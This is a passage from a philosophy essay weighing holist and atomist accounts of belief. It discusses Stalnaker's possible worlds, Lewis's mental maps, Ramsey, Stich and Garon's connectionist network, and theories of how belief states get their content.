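Stalnaker noticed that his rule makes beliefs look like "something negative". To believe that zebras do not wear overcoats is to have a belief state that contains no world in which they do. A person can be in such a state without having thought about zebras or clothes, so the holist does not need to divide beliefs into stored ones and others that depend on them.

A person can even believe something *because* she has never thought about it. Stalnaker points out that people often see that the solution to a riddle is correct as soon as they think of it. One puzzle asks people to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pencil. Most people assume that the lines must stay inside the square. When someone suggests that they needn't, people drop the assumption and can find the solution. This is awkward for atomists who say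 that a person tacitly believes whatever she would explicitly represent if the subject came up, because she would reject this assumption once it came up. An atomist might reply that she never believed it and merely failed to consider an option. But we would explain her unsuccessful attempts by what she was assuming, just as we explain other actions by what people believe.

Stalnaker also uses possible worlds to describe partial understanding. A small child who says that his daddy is a doctor partly understands his own words, because he can sort a limited range of possibilities correctly. He might distinguish a father who is a doctor from one who drives a bus, but not from one who is a nurse. As he learns more, he can sort more possibilities. An atomist has to decide whether the child has an inner word that means *doctor*, whereas a holist only has to say which possibilities the child can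 distinguish.

The two examples show that the negative rule needs some care, because a possibility that someone has never considered may be one she has excluded or one on which she has no opinion. We count the puzzle-solver as believing that the possibility she overlooks does not obtain, but we don't credit the child with a view about possibilities he cannot yet tell apart. The person's behavior seems to determine which case it is. The puzzle-solver draws her lines as if they had to stay inside the square, but nothing the child does depends on whether his father is a doctor rather than a nurse.

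In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) asks whether a report of someone's belief is also a claim about how she stores it. In his example, a man called Angus seems to believe that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When he wanted to travel from Edinburgh to whichever city was closer, he went to Liverpool, and if asked whether he has the belief, he says yes without hesitation. But Angus might have no inner sentence about this. He might instead consult a mental map and see that London is farther away, or store the information in an inner code whose structure is nothing like that of the English sentence. Stalnaker thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Angus does not really believe what he thinks he believes. If belief reports were also claims about storage, they would be much more speculative than they seem, and people would have much less authority about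 their own beliefs.

An atomist could say that Angus believes it implicitly, because he would form the right sentence if asked. Stalnaker calls this speculation too. To answer the question, Angus has to work out the structure of the English sentence he has heard. But that is information about a sentence, and he may still keep his information about distances on the map.

I find this argument convincing against the view that the ordinary meaning of "believes" requires a matching inner sentence. It leaves open whether people have such sentences, and Stalnaker says there may be good empirical reasons to think they store at least some information in that form.

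### Lewis's test and the plural "beliefs"

Lewis develops his position by arguing with an imaginary opponent, Strawman, who resembles many real defenders of the language of thought. Strawman maintains that our everyday understanding of the mind already includes inner sentences. Lewis thinks it leaves open whether they exist. He uses his torn sheet of paper to explain the disagreement, and he calls a representation language-like insofar as its pieces carry "parts of the content" by themselves.

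A page of sentences passes this test, because someone can cut out "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" and nothing else. A scrap of the map that shows this also shows something about the size and shape of the two suburbs, and cutting away all of that would remove the fact that one is east of the other. Lewis concludes that no scrap of a map is a good candidate for being *one* belief, because it would have to be big enough to show something definite but so small that no part of it did.

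David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who defended the map view in a 1996 textbook, added that there is no preferred way to cut up the map. Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, quotes their remark that there are "many jigsaw puzzles you might make out of the map". None of these puzzles can claim to divide the map into its basic units, as a sentence might be said to divide into words. Maps also show more than they need to. In an example from the online lecture notes *Language of Thought*, nobody can draw Tasmania on a map as an island without also placing it south of the Australian mainland, even if the mapmaker had no interest in where it lies.

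A hologram is even less like a page of writing. If someone breaks a hologram of the map into pieces, each piece will still show how the suburbs are arranged, but in less detail. Lewis says the same of connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units and store what they have learned in the connections between them.

Lewis thinks the plural "beliefs" is bogus if the mind is like a map or a hologram, but grammar cannot tell us whether the plural is bogus. He illustrates this with "the shivers". It isn't obvious that there is such a thing as one shiver, and a single back-and-forth movement does not seem to deserve the name. But suppose a burst of activity in a control neuron sets a person shivering for four seconds, and this happens every two seconds. Then her shivering consists of overlapping shivers, each with its own cause, and the plural is genuine. We would need physiology to find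 out whether shivering works this way. Similarly, "beliefs" would be a genuine plural if each belief were a sentence in the belief box.

Lewis held that content belongs to the whole system of beliefs *and desires*, a larger unit than the belief state, because he thought the system gets its content from the behaviour it would make sensible. He left open whether the system divides into "contentful snippets". Atomists have to rule out the possibility that belief is like his map, but he offered no evidence that it is.

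Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, accept that everyday psychology does not include a language of thought. They deny that this matters much, since most defenders of a language of thought have always treated it as an empirical hypothesis. Lewis anticipated that opponents might retreat to cognitive science. He replied that "belief" is everyday psychology's name for a state it posits, so an opponent who abandons everyday psychology can no longer appeal to what we would say about imagined cases. Margolis and Laurence answer that ordinary people often absorb scientific theories, as they did with the four humours and Freudian repression, and that philosophers may do the same. They add that psychologists might discover that inner sentences fill the roles that everyday psychology describes.

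They also suggest a way for atomists to avoid Lewis's starting point. Perhaps "belief" refers to whatever kind of state has been causing us to use the word, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. William Lycan held a view like this, on which the word "points dimly toward a natural kind" that a mature psychology will reveal. If that kind turned out to be stored sentences, belief reports would have depended on stored sentences all along.

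The comparison with water seems weaker in Angus's case. People might well refuse to call a liquid "water" if it only looked and tasted like water. But if psychologists found inner sentences in everyone else and a map in Angus, it is much harder to believe that people would stop saying he thinks Liverpool is nearer, when he plans his journeys accordingly and gives the right answer to anyone who asks.

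### What the state represents and how the brain stores it

Stalnaker's set of worlds and Lewis's map often appear together, but the set of worlds is an account of a belief state's content, while the map is a suggestion about the vehicle that carries it. The woman who heard the rain could store the same content, her three open worlds, as two sentences, as three pictures of the street, or as a pattern of connections in which nobody could find sentences or pictures.

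A map can also have a content that no set of worlds captures. Suppose a printer marks the straight-line distances between three towns as 5, 5 and 20 kilometres. No possible arrangement of towns fits those figures, so no world matches the map. On Stalnaker's model, every impossible map would have the same content, the empty set, although readers can easily tell such maps apart.

An atomist can also use possible worlds. She can say that "It is raining" has worlds 1 to 4 as its content, that "The trams are running or the café is open" has its own set of worlds, and that the woman's overall view is the overlap of the two sets. The result is the same as the holist's, but the order of explanation differs. The atomist starts with the contents of separate items and combines them, while the holist starts with the whole state and derives the separate beliefs from it.

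Objections to mental maps therefore refute holism only if they also apply to every other way of storing a belief state as a whole. The successes of the possible-worlds model also do not show that anyone has a map in their head.

### What maps can express

Margolis and Laurence think maps are poorly suited to represent much of what people believe. They ask what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that it isn't true that either determinism is false or people lack free will. They ask the same about the belief that some sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee, and the belief that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win.

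These examples pose no special difficulty for sets of worlds. Sam has that belief about Cathy in some worlds and not in others, and someone can rule out the worlds in which he doesn't. The coffee belief excludes worlds in which the sugar would stay in a lump. The belief about determinism excludes every world except those in which determinism is true and people have free will. If the two are incompatible, there are no such worlds, but then the difficulty comes from believing something impossible rather than from maps. The objection therefore applies only to the suggestion about storage.

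It has real force there, even for very simple beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open how many lakes there are, their shapes and their exact locations. A map cannot do this so easily, because a mapmaker who draws lakes has to draw a specific number of them in specific places. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the woman with the flatmate. An ordinary map of her street could show trams running, or the café open, or both, but it is hard to see how it could show only that at least one of these is the case.

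One reply is to enrich the map with symbols. Blumson calls it a "mere contingency" that ordinary maps lack negation and disjunction, since other diagrams have them. In a system invented by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, a person asserts two claims together by writing them side by side, and denies a claim by circling it. To record that the trams are running or the café is open, she writes "trams" in one circle and "café" in another, and draws a larger circle around both. She thereby denies that both claims are false. To express a conditional, she writes the "if" part next to a circled "then" part and circles the two together. With these two devices she can express anything that "and", "or" and "not" can express.

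But the repair makes the map more like a page of sentences. Someone could cut out the larger circle and have a scrap whose only content is that the trams are running or the café is open. Lewis recognised language by this kind of separability. Greenberg borrows the phrase "picture-language hybrids" for ordinary maps, which already mix drawing with names and conventional signs. If beliefs were like these hybrids, the mind might have separable items for some beliefs and not for others.

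Peirce's circles also do not cover all the examples. His conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so it would be true of any coffee to which nobody adds sugar, even if the sugar would not have dissolved. To show what Sam thinks, a mapmaker would need something like the thought bubbles in a comic, with different bubbles for believing, saying and hoping, one inside another.

Some negations may not need extra symbols. On a map that uses grey for mountains, a gap between two grey patches seems to show that there are no mountains there. In Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi's theory of maps, the grey shading is accurate only if the shaded places are mountainous and the unshaded places on the map are not. Blumson thinks instead that readers infer that the gap has no mountains because a helpful mapmaker would otherwise have shaded it, just as someone who rejects a trip to Portugal because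 it is "too mountainous" suggests, without saying so, that Spain would be all right.

Another reply is to posit more than one map. Michael Rescorla has pointed to robots that find their way by assigning probabilities to many maps and updating those probabilities as evidence comes in. The woman could likewise have three maps of her street, one for each world she leaves open. This suits the holist, because none of the three maps has the content that the trams are running or the café is open, and she does not believe what any one of them shows. Only the collection represents what she believes. However, the number of maps doubles with every independent question she leaves open. Twenty open questions would require more than a million maps, so a brain that worked this way would need a more compact way to record the collection.

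A holist can follow Ramsey in treating beliefs in conditionals and generalisations as rules for using the map. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker similarly suggests that we understand conditionals as projections onto the world of our policies for changing our beliefs. Someone who believes that the sugar would dissolve is ready to picture sweet coffee when she learns that somebody has added sugar. This seems a plausible description of what people do, but it concedes that the map by itself does not represent everything a person believes, since some beliefs are rules for revising it.

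Margolis and Laurence give another argument, about simple beliefs, that does not depend on logical vocabulary. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" has exactly one content. If language expresses thought, and understanding a sentence generally involves having a thought with the same content, then there must be a thought with just this content. So thoughts are like sentences in the way that Lewis said maps are not.

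The argument supports a claim about thinking better than one about believing, because people understand "Los Angeles is north of San Francisco" without believing it. At most, the argument shows that someone who understands a sentence forms a thought with a single content while she is considering it. She may have formed that thought by consulting a map, as Angus did, and need not keep it afterwards.

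Even with these replies, the map view remains sketchy. Margolis and Laurence complain that Lewis says little about what makes a representation map-like. *Language of Thought* reports a related objection, that the hypothesis of inner sentences at least implies that the mind works like a computer, whereas a system of mental maps could be a mess. It replies that we should expect a mess from a product of nature, and that machines can reason with maps to some extent. Cruise missiles, for example, stay on course by combining earlier maps with new information. *Using and understanding maps* raises a harder objection, that no single notion of representation fits every map. If so, calling belief map-like tells us little unless we specify the kind of map.

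### Whether maps have the structure of language

Elisabeth Camp complains in *Thinking with maps* (2007) that philosophers pay almost no attention to maps, charts and diagrams, and assume that thought must closely match language. Blumson thinks maps and languages differ much less than they seem to. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson had used maps to challenge Fodor's inference from productivity and systematicity to inner sentences. Blumson argues that maps are productive and systematic for the same reason languages are, so they do not provide a rival explanation.

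Fodor's explanation was that sentences have parts that can recur in other sentences. Maps have such parts too, since a map of Sydney can be part of a map of New South Wales, Australia or the world. Maps also have recursive rules, which can be applied again to their own results. On a contour map, one rule might give the height of the smallest circle, and another might make each surrounding line a fixed interval lower than the line inside it. Someone who knows these two rules can read a hill with six contour lines or six hundred. Blumson says the lack of smallest parts doesn't prevent this, because the rules can start with medium-sized parts.

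He also objects that Lewis's definition of "language-like", as worded, would include maps, because the lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere, which is part of what the whole map represents. But this objection takes "parts of the content" to mean parts of the thing represented. The person tearing up the sheet wanted a scrap with only one particular true-or-false content. The lower half of a world map represents thousands of facts, so it isn't what she wanted.

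Camp (2018) resists assimilating maps to sentences. She argues that the structure of propositions is, among other things, recursive and asymmetrical, and that there is little positive evidence of such structure in maps, which she says arrange their elements in a "non-hierarchical, holistic" way. She accepts that many maps have a formal semantics and a logic, so she and Blumson disagree partly about how much structure a representation needs before we should compare it to a sentence.

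If Blumson is right, he helps defenders of the language of thought against one objection, because productivity and systematicity would still be evidence that thought has reusable parts. He does not help content atomists, and he explicitly sets aside the debate between atomism and holism. Atomists need a separate vehicle for each core belief, with exactly that belief's content. In Casati and Varzi's theory, the natural parts of a map are its colours. Removing all the grey from a map of Europe would remove the Alps, the Pyrenees and the Carpathians together. No part of the map carries only the information that the Alps are mountainous. The parts of a mind built like this would be more like Colin McGinn's bundles than like single beliefs.

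Blumson does point to a way of identifying the parts of such a system, which he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Consider a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might have learned twenty words, or she might have learned the hundred sentences separately, as one learns phrases from a guidebook. We can tell which by seeing which sentences she stops understanding at the same time. If she forgets a name and can no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it, she had learned words. We could use the same method on beliefs, by finding out what else a person forgets when she forgets that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy.

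## Whether a single belief can be a cause

We can also look for separate parts in a belief state by asking which beliefs make a person act. We often say that someone acted because of one belief and not another that she also held. Atomists take this to show that the two beliefs are separate items in her head, since only one of them caused her action.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some email and believes she can do so from there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be in. Either reason would have been enough to make her go, but according to everyday psychology, she might have gone only because of the second.

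An obvious test for a cause, asking what would have happened without it, doesn't help here. If Alice had thought her assistant was at home, she would have gone anyway, to send her email. If he was her reason for going, it must be because of something that actually happened in her. For example, she might have spent the walk rehearsing what she would ask him, and remembered the email only when she sat down at her desk.

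Atomists have a simple explanation. Alice had stored one item about her assistant and another about email. She retrieved the item about her assistant, which combined with her desire to talk to him and caused her to go. She did not retrieve the item about email. If she had only one belief state, and all of it caused her to go, it is hard to see how one of her beliefs could have played no part.

One could object that only Alice's *desires* need to be separate. Ramsey and colleagues avoid this objection with another example, which involves only beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact shows that the butler is lying. Clouseau might infer this from what he knows about the train, without using what he has long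 known about the hotel.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the view, which these explanations seem to assume, that beliefs and similar states are functionally discrete, have contents, and cause other such states and eventually behaviour. A functionally discrete state can appear, disappear and have effects independently of the others. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and propositional modularity allows for such dependence. But once Henry has this background knowledge, he can gain or lose the belief about the keys by itself.

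Most models of memory before 1990 had this feature. One popular kind uses a diagram with a separate node for each proposition, linked to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave everything else unchanged. When the model searches its memory to answer a question, it may reach the answer without activating that node, so it makes sense to ask whether the model used the information about paws.

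### A network that learned sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built a small connectionist network to show what a memory without propositional modularity might be like. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each connection between units had a weight, which determined how strongly one unit affected the next. A unit could also have a bias, a number that made it more or less active regardless of its input.

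They coded each sentence as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest.

| Sentence | Code for the subject | Code for the rest | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |

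The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones. Back propagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two sentences that were not in the training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

The trained network has the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that information. If each input unit connects to each hidden unit, there are 68 weights, and the network uses many of them for any one answer. Each weight also contributes to many answers. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the weights on the connections from the first two input units affect the answer to every question. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's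 representation of one particular proposition helped to produce a given answer.

They then trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, the new sentence would add a node. The second network differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because separately trained networks usually differ throughout even when they have learned the same things. The fact that a single weight helps with many sentences is better evidence, and it does not depend on comparing two networks.

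### If human memory works like the network

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best models of human memory, then nobody has any beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs *eliminativism*. The conclusion applies only to models that spread their information widely, have hidden units that do not stand for anything recognisable, and are meant to describe thinking itself rather than the machinery that carries it out. Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that such models are right, and they expect some readers to find eliminativism so absurd that they reject the models instead.

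There were other reasons to doubt the models in 1990. Critics, including Daniel Dennett, thought that a network might learn twenty sentences but never hundreds of thousands. Present-day language models have made this objection obsolete. Another objection was that Henry can remember where his keys are after being told once, whereas the network needs retraining to learn anything new. Neither objection affects the conditional, which is only about what would follow *if* the models were right.

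Some critics suggested that the network does store each proposition separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code like this in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one.

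Others proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives that sentence. But this pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, and most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, which is closer to a lasting belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the network's dispositions are not separate enough. If Clouseau's memory were like the network, nothing would count as his disposition about the train being active while his disposition about the hotel was idle.

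One can also accept that the network has no separate parts for separate propositions but deny that eliminativism follows. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that there is no general rule for telling whether a new theory corrects our view of something or shows that it never existed. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary view of tables and chairs, but doesn't imply that there are none. Bogdan (2015) goes further. He thinks everyday psychology is a practice of collecting and sharing information about other people, not a theory of how the mind works inside, so discoveries about the mind's architecture can neither refute nor confirm it.

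Ramsey and colleagues themselves describe the network's information as stored "holistically". Content holists can answer more directly that this threatens belief only if belief requires separate parts. But they still have to explain how Clouseau could have used one of his beliefs and not the other.

### Lewis on "because he believes"

Lewis thought holists could keep explanations like "he walked east because he believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy". The sentence can mean that he walked east because he has a system of beliefs according to which, among other things, Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. On this reading, the whole system causes him to walk.

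On one way of counting, the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy is the state of having *some* mental map or other that shows this. Countless different maps do, so being in that state means having this map, or that one, or another. Lewis was willing to call this state one belief, as long as nobody then gave that single belief a causal role.

He seems to deny it a causal role for a reason he gives elsewhere in the same paper, when discussing a different property. Suppose someone fries some meat in Footscray, another suburb of Melbourne. The meat then has the property of having been either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. It would be absurd to say that this property cooked the meat, because the frying alone cooked it, and we would be counting causes twice. Likewise, the walker's actual map caused him to go east, and the fact that he had one of the many maps that show Collingwood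 in that direction was not a further cause.

Lewis's reading lets holists accept explanations of the form "because he believes", but it doesn't distinguish Alice's reasons. She went to the office because she was in a single belief state, according to which her assistant would be there and she could send email from there. So on this reading, it is true both that she went because she believed her assistant would be there and that she went because she believed she could send email from there.

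A holist can do better by distinguishing what a person has stored from what she uses. Suppose a walker's map shows a church and a bridge, either of which would be enough for her to know where to turn, and she looks for the church. It is natural to say that she turned there because the map showed the church, even though no detachable piece of the map shows only that. The church mattered rather than the bridge because of how she used the map. Similarly, Clouseau might have one large representation of the village and consult only what it shows about the train.

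Holists can describe the case this way only if some process in Clouseau can respond to what his belief state represents about trains without responding to what it represents about hotels. The sixteen-sentence network has no obvious equivalent, because its answers rely so heavily on the same weights. The process might well involve a passing thought that the train is out of service, and this thought might have its own vehicle, but Clouseau need not have stored the thought before or afterwards.

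### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in papers from 1988 onwards, gave a more general account of how a feature can explain an event without itself producing it. Suppose someone heats water in a closed flask until the glass cracks. Certain molecules hit the glass and break it. The temperature does not itself break the glass, but at that temperature some molecules or other were bound to hit it hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the cracking, meaning that it ensures the presence of something that produces the effect. They compare it to a computer program, which ensures that the right things happen in the machine, although electrical events produce them.

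A belief can explain an action in the same way. If a man wants to go to Collingwood and his belief state represents it as lying to the east, something in his brain will make him walk east, whether he has stored a map, a list of sentences or a set of weights. This also helps with another complaint by Ramsey and colleagues, who argue that all the possible networks containing the information that dogs have fur share nothing that a connectionist could describe. On their view, "believes that dogs have fur" would therefore not pick out a scientifically useful kind. But wine glasses, biscuits and dry twigs have very different structures, and their fragility still explains why they break when someone steps on them.

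Jaegwon Kim objects that such explanations leave the higher-level feature with no causal power. On his view, citing the feature only gives us information about the real causes, which are all at the lower level. *Causal Explanation* defends Jackson and Pettit against this objection. The outcome of the dispute matters less to a holist who agrees with Lewis, since she has already denied that the single belief is a separate cause. She needs "because he believes" to be true and informative, which it can be even if Kim is right.

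Program explanation still does not identify which of her reasons Alice acted on, because her belief about email also ensured that something would take her to the office. A holist can make some progress by describing what Alice did in more detail. Suppose she could have sent the email at any time, but set off at eleven because her assistant comes in at eleven. Then her belief about him explains why she left when she did, and her belief about email does not. Clouseau may likewise reveal his reasoning by telling the butler that there was no train that morning.

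Atomists can reply that one belief might have been idle even if it would have led to the same behaviour. They may be right, but the idea is much less compelling without some difference in what the person thought, did or would have done. If Alice rehearsed her questions and timed her walk to meet her assistant, we have good reason to say that she went in order to see him, but we can't tell from this how she stored the information that he would be in.

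### Which belief gets Cynthia off the couch

Eric Schwitzgebel (2019) turns the causal argument against atomists. He attributes two claims about causes to the strong form of representationalism that he opposes. *Kinematics* says that rational actions arise when beliefs and desires interact in virtue of their specific contents. *Specificity* says that an action results from retrieving a specific set of beliefs and desires, and not others closely related to them.

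Cynthia, with her billion beliefs about the beer in her fridge, gets up from the couch to get a beer. If Kinematics and Specificity are true, there must be an exact answer to which of those beliefs she retrieved. She might have retrieved only the belief that there is beer in the fridge, only the belief that there is Lucky Lager in the door, or 37 beliefs, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks it is not a real problem because no sensible theory of the mind would raise it. If someone explains that Cynthia got up because she believes there is beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to examine her brain and announce that the explanation was wrong because the belief that moved her was about Lucky Lager in the door. He compares demanding an exact answer to expecting one exactly correct sentence to state the cause of the First World War.

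An atomist can answer that Cynthia stored only a few of the billion beliefs, and that the rest are tacit. This leaves fewer candidate causes, but it undermines the original argument. Suppose she had stored only "There are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". We would still be right to say that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, even though that belief would have no vehicle of its own. If "because she believes" does not require a vehicle with exactly that content in Cynthia's case, we cannot assume that it does in Alice's.

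One might try to find out which beliefs Cynthia had stored by timing her answers, assuming that people take longer to infer something than to retrieve it. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel doubts that we could separate the extra time inference takes from the time it takes to understand differently worded questions.

Another reply is that Cynthia retrieved one complicated representation of the fridge, including the brand, the number of bottles and her uncertainty about both. But this would be something like a map, which suits holists better than atomists. Schwitzgebel adds that it might be too complicated to use all at once. Cynthia would then have to use only some aspects of it, and we could ask which ones. Holists who appeal to maps face this question too, but they can accept a vague answer. A person looking at a map may attend to roughly one area,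 and nobody expects a complete list of the facts she took in.

In his 2019 post, Schwitzgebel offered his opponents three options. They could accept his description and bet that the mind works that way, against the trend of research on deep learning. They could concede that the underlying representations differ greatly in content from the beliefs we ascribe, and so lose their causal explanation. Or they could look for a weaker view, which he expected to have both drawbacks. Mandelbaum replied in the comments that the description was fair, apart from some quibbles, and that he was inclined to take the bet. He sees growing evidence for a language of thought, even in insects, and does not regard deep learning as a model of the human mind, though he admitted that this was a statement of faith.

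In the same exchange, Mandelbaum said he is not trying to define belief. He wants to know whether cognitive science has states that resemble everyday beliefs closely enough to explain why everyday psychology works so well, but differ enough to explain why it sometimes fails. Such states could exist, and cause actions just as he describes, even if our ordinary explanation of Cynthia's behaviour does not depend on one that means exactly "there is beer in the fridge".

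Representationalists also argue that a disposition cannot explain an action by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something happens to it, and they think Cynthia got off the couch because a representation was activated in her. Schwitzgebel agrees that some mechanism explains what she did, and that it may involve representations, but he denies that these representations must match the beliefs we ascribe to her. We can explain why someone talks to strangers at parties by saying that she is an extravert, without supposing that a distinct state in her head encodes her extraversion.

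The examples of Alice and Cynthia are compatible, because the beliefs in Alice's example differ more than those in Cynthia's. We readily distinguish going to see an assistant from going to send email, but we don't usually distinguish going to the fridge because there is beer in it from going because there is beer in its door. When we do make such fine distinctions, we can often explain them by what the person would have done otherwise. If Cynthia will drink only Lucky Lager, it is more accurate to say that she got up because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the fridge, since she wouldn't have got up for any other beer.

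The causal argument is therefore a good argument against the view that a belief state can only act as a whole. People can use some of what they believe while ignoring the rest, and a theory of belief has to allow for this. But the argument does not show that what they use is stored in pieces whose contents exactly match the beliefs we ascribe. Clouseau might have caught the butler by consulting everything he knew about the morning's trains, including which were running, when they left and where they stopped. He could have done this without thinking about the hotel, and without having stored a separate item whose only content was that the morning train was out of service.

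## What gives a belief state its content

A person's thought about the morning train is also a state of their brain. A materialist has to explain why that state is about a train, rather than something else or nothing at all, without assuming that anything else in the person's head already has content. Atomists usually start with the smallest parts of a thought and use their content to explain the content of the whole, while holists usually start with the whole belief state, or with a person's beliefs and desires together, and explain the content of the parts from there.

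### Starting from inner words

Strawman, Lewis's imaginary opponent, illustrates the atomist's approach with a man called André. One word in a thinker's language of thought is causally connected to André, and another to the property of being French. Combined in the right way, the two words form a sentence that is true if André is French. If this sentence is in the thinker's belief box, she believes that André is French. A limited number of causal connections, with rules for combining words, can therefore give truth conditions to an unlimited number of sentences.

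A causal account of content has to allow for mistakes. On a dark night, a cow might cause someone to think "horse". If an inner word stood for whatever caused it, "horse" would mean *horse or cow on a dark night*, and the person would not be mistaken. Jerry Fodor replied that cows cause the word only because horses do. If horses did not cause it, cows would not either, but horses would still cause it even if nobody mistook a cow for one. A word like "or" needs a different account, since there are no *ors* in the environment to cause it. Margolis and Laurence note that Fodor explained such words by their role in thinking.

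Lewis doubted that Strawman could say how inner words connect to the right things. Causal theories of reference work best for public names. For example, parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name, intending to use it for the same person. But these intentions already have content, so a theory of where all mental content comes from cannot rely on them.

### Starting from the whole state

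In *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone desires that p if she is inclined to act in ways that would make p more likely if her beliefs were true. She believes that p if she is inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. For example, a woman who wants coffee and believes that the café is open will tend to go there, which would get her coffee if she is right.

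Neither the definition of belief nor that of desire can be applied without the other, but they need not be viciously circular. Lewis showed how to define several mental terms at once by the joint causes and effects of the states they name. In the same way, a detective can describe two conspirators by what they did with each other before she knows who either of them is. However, too many pairs of beliefs and desires fit such a description for it to single out one pair.

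Suppose Piotr takes an umbrella when the sky is dark, and uses a towel if he gets caught in the rain. We would normally say that he wants to be dry and believes that umbrellas and towels help. But we could also say that he wants to be wet and believes that umbrellas and towels make people wet. If he buys waterproof boots, we can say he expects them to soak his feet, and if he puts the towel down once his hair is dry, we can say he believes his hair is now wet. Everything he does still makes sense given his beliefs and desires if we swap "wet" and "dry" throughout them. Asking him would not settle which description is right, because he might use the word "dry" to mean wet.

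Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, says that almost any beliefs can be reconciled with a person's behaviour by adjusting her desires. He had gone further in *Inquiry*, with the example of Mary, who plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. On a planet exactly like ours, a woman exactly like Mary would have the same dispositions but would want to annoy a different man. Stalnaker concluded that we can learn nothing about the content of Mary's attitudes from her dispositions, because the contents of belief and desire cancel out.

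Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role* (2024), objects that this does not follow. Most complete hypotheses about what a person believes and desires make no sense of what she does. Schwarz's own beliefs and desires, for example, would not explain why anyone was playing the cello at that hour. Piotr carries an umbrella. He might want to be dry or wet, and he might believe that umbrellas keep people dry or make them wet. Only two of the four combinations explain why he carries one, but each of the two beliefs appears in one of them, so behaviour can rule out many combinations without ruling out any single belief.

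In addition to a link with behaviour, Stalnaker required that a belief *indicate* what it is about, as the rings of a tree indicate its age. In optimal conditions, a person is in the state of believing that p only if p, and she is in that state because of p or something that entails p. The state that makes Piotr reach for a towel is, in optimal conditions, caused by water on his skin, so it is the belief that he is wet, and the swapped interpretation is wrong.

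Stalnaker therefore relies on causal connections with the world, as Fodor does, but he connects them to states of believing rather than to inner words. He also has a similar problem with error, because his account depends on which conditions count as optimal. In *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's requirement that a theory of this kind describe those conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings, so it can't just say that conditions are optimal when a person correctly interprets what she sees.

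### Lewis's further constraints

Lewis agreed with behaviourists in looking for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of behaviour, but he applied this method to an inner state rather than directly to the person. He thought the state's content is the system of beliefs and desires that makes best sense of the behaviour it typically causes in creatures of that kind. On this view, someone who is completely paralysed can have a rich mental life. The state can also keep its usual content in an unusual person in whom it has strange effects, because its content depends on what it does in more typical members of the species.

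Making sense of someone also takes more than finding goals that her actions would serve. Lewis held that some rationality is constitutive of having beliefs and desires, so a state without it would not have the content attributed to it. People constantly pick up new beliefs from perception, most of them true, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. There are also limits to what they find credible and what they want for its own sake. Lewis's example of a desire outside these limits, borrowed from Elizabeth Anscombe, is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The swapped interpretation of Piotr does badly by these standards, because it has him still believing that towels make people wet after a lifetime of using them.

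Lewis did not think that people are perfectly rational, since they overlook things, make bad inferences and hold inconsistent beliefs. He thought everyday psychology describes creatures that are roughly rational, and that a state can count as a belief even if it plays the role of belief imperfectly.

These constraints still allow some strange interpretations. Say that something is *dret* if it is dry and the year is before 2200, or if it is wet and the year is 2200 or later. On one of these interpretations, Piotr wants to be dret and believes that umbrellas keep people dret. Every umbrella he has used has kept him dret, and being dret has caused the same perceptions in him as being dry. Even if he left an umbrella to his descendants for use in 2200, we could say he expected it to keep them dret, which by then would mean being wet.

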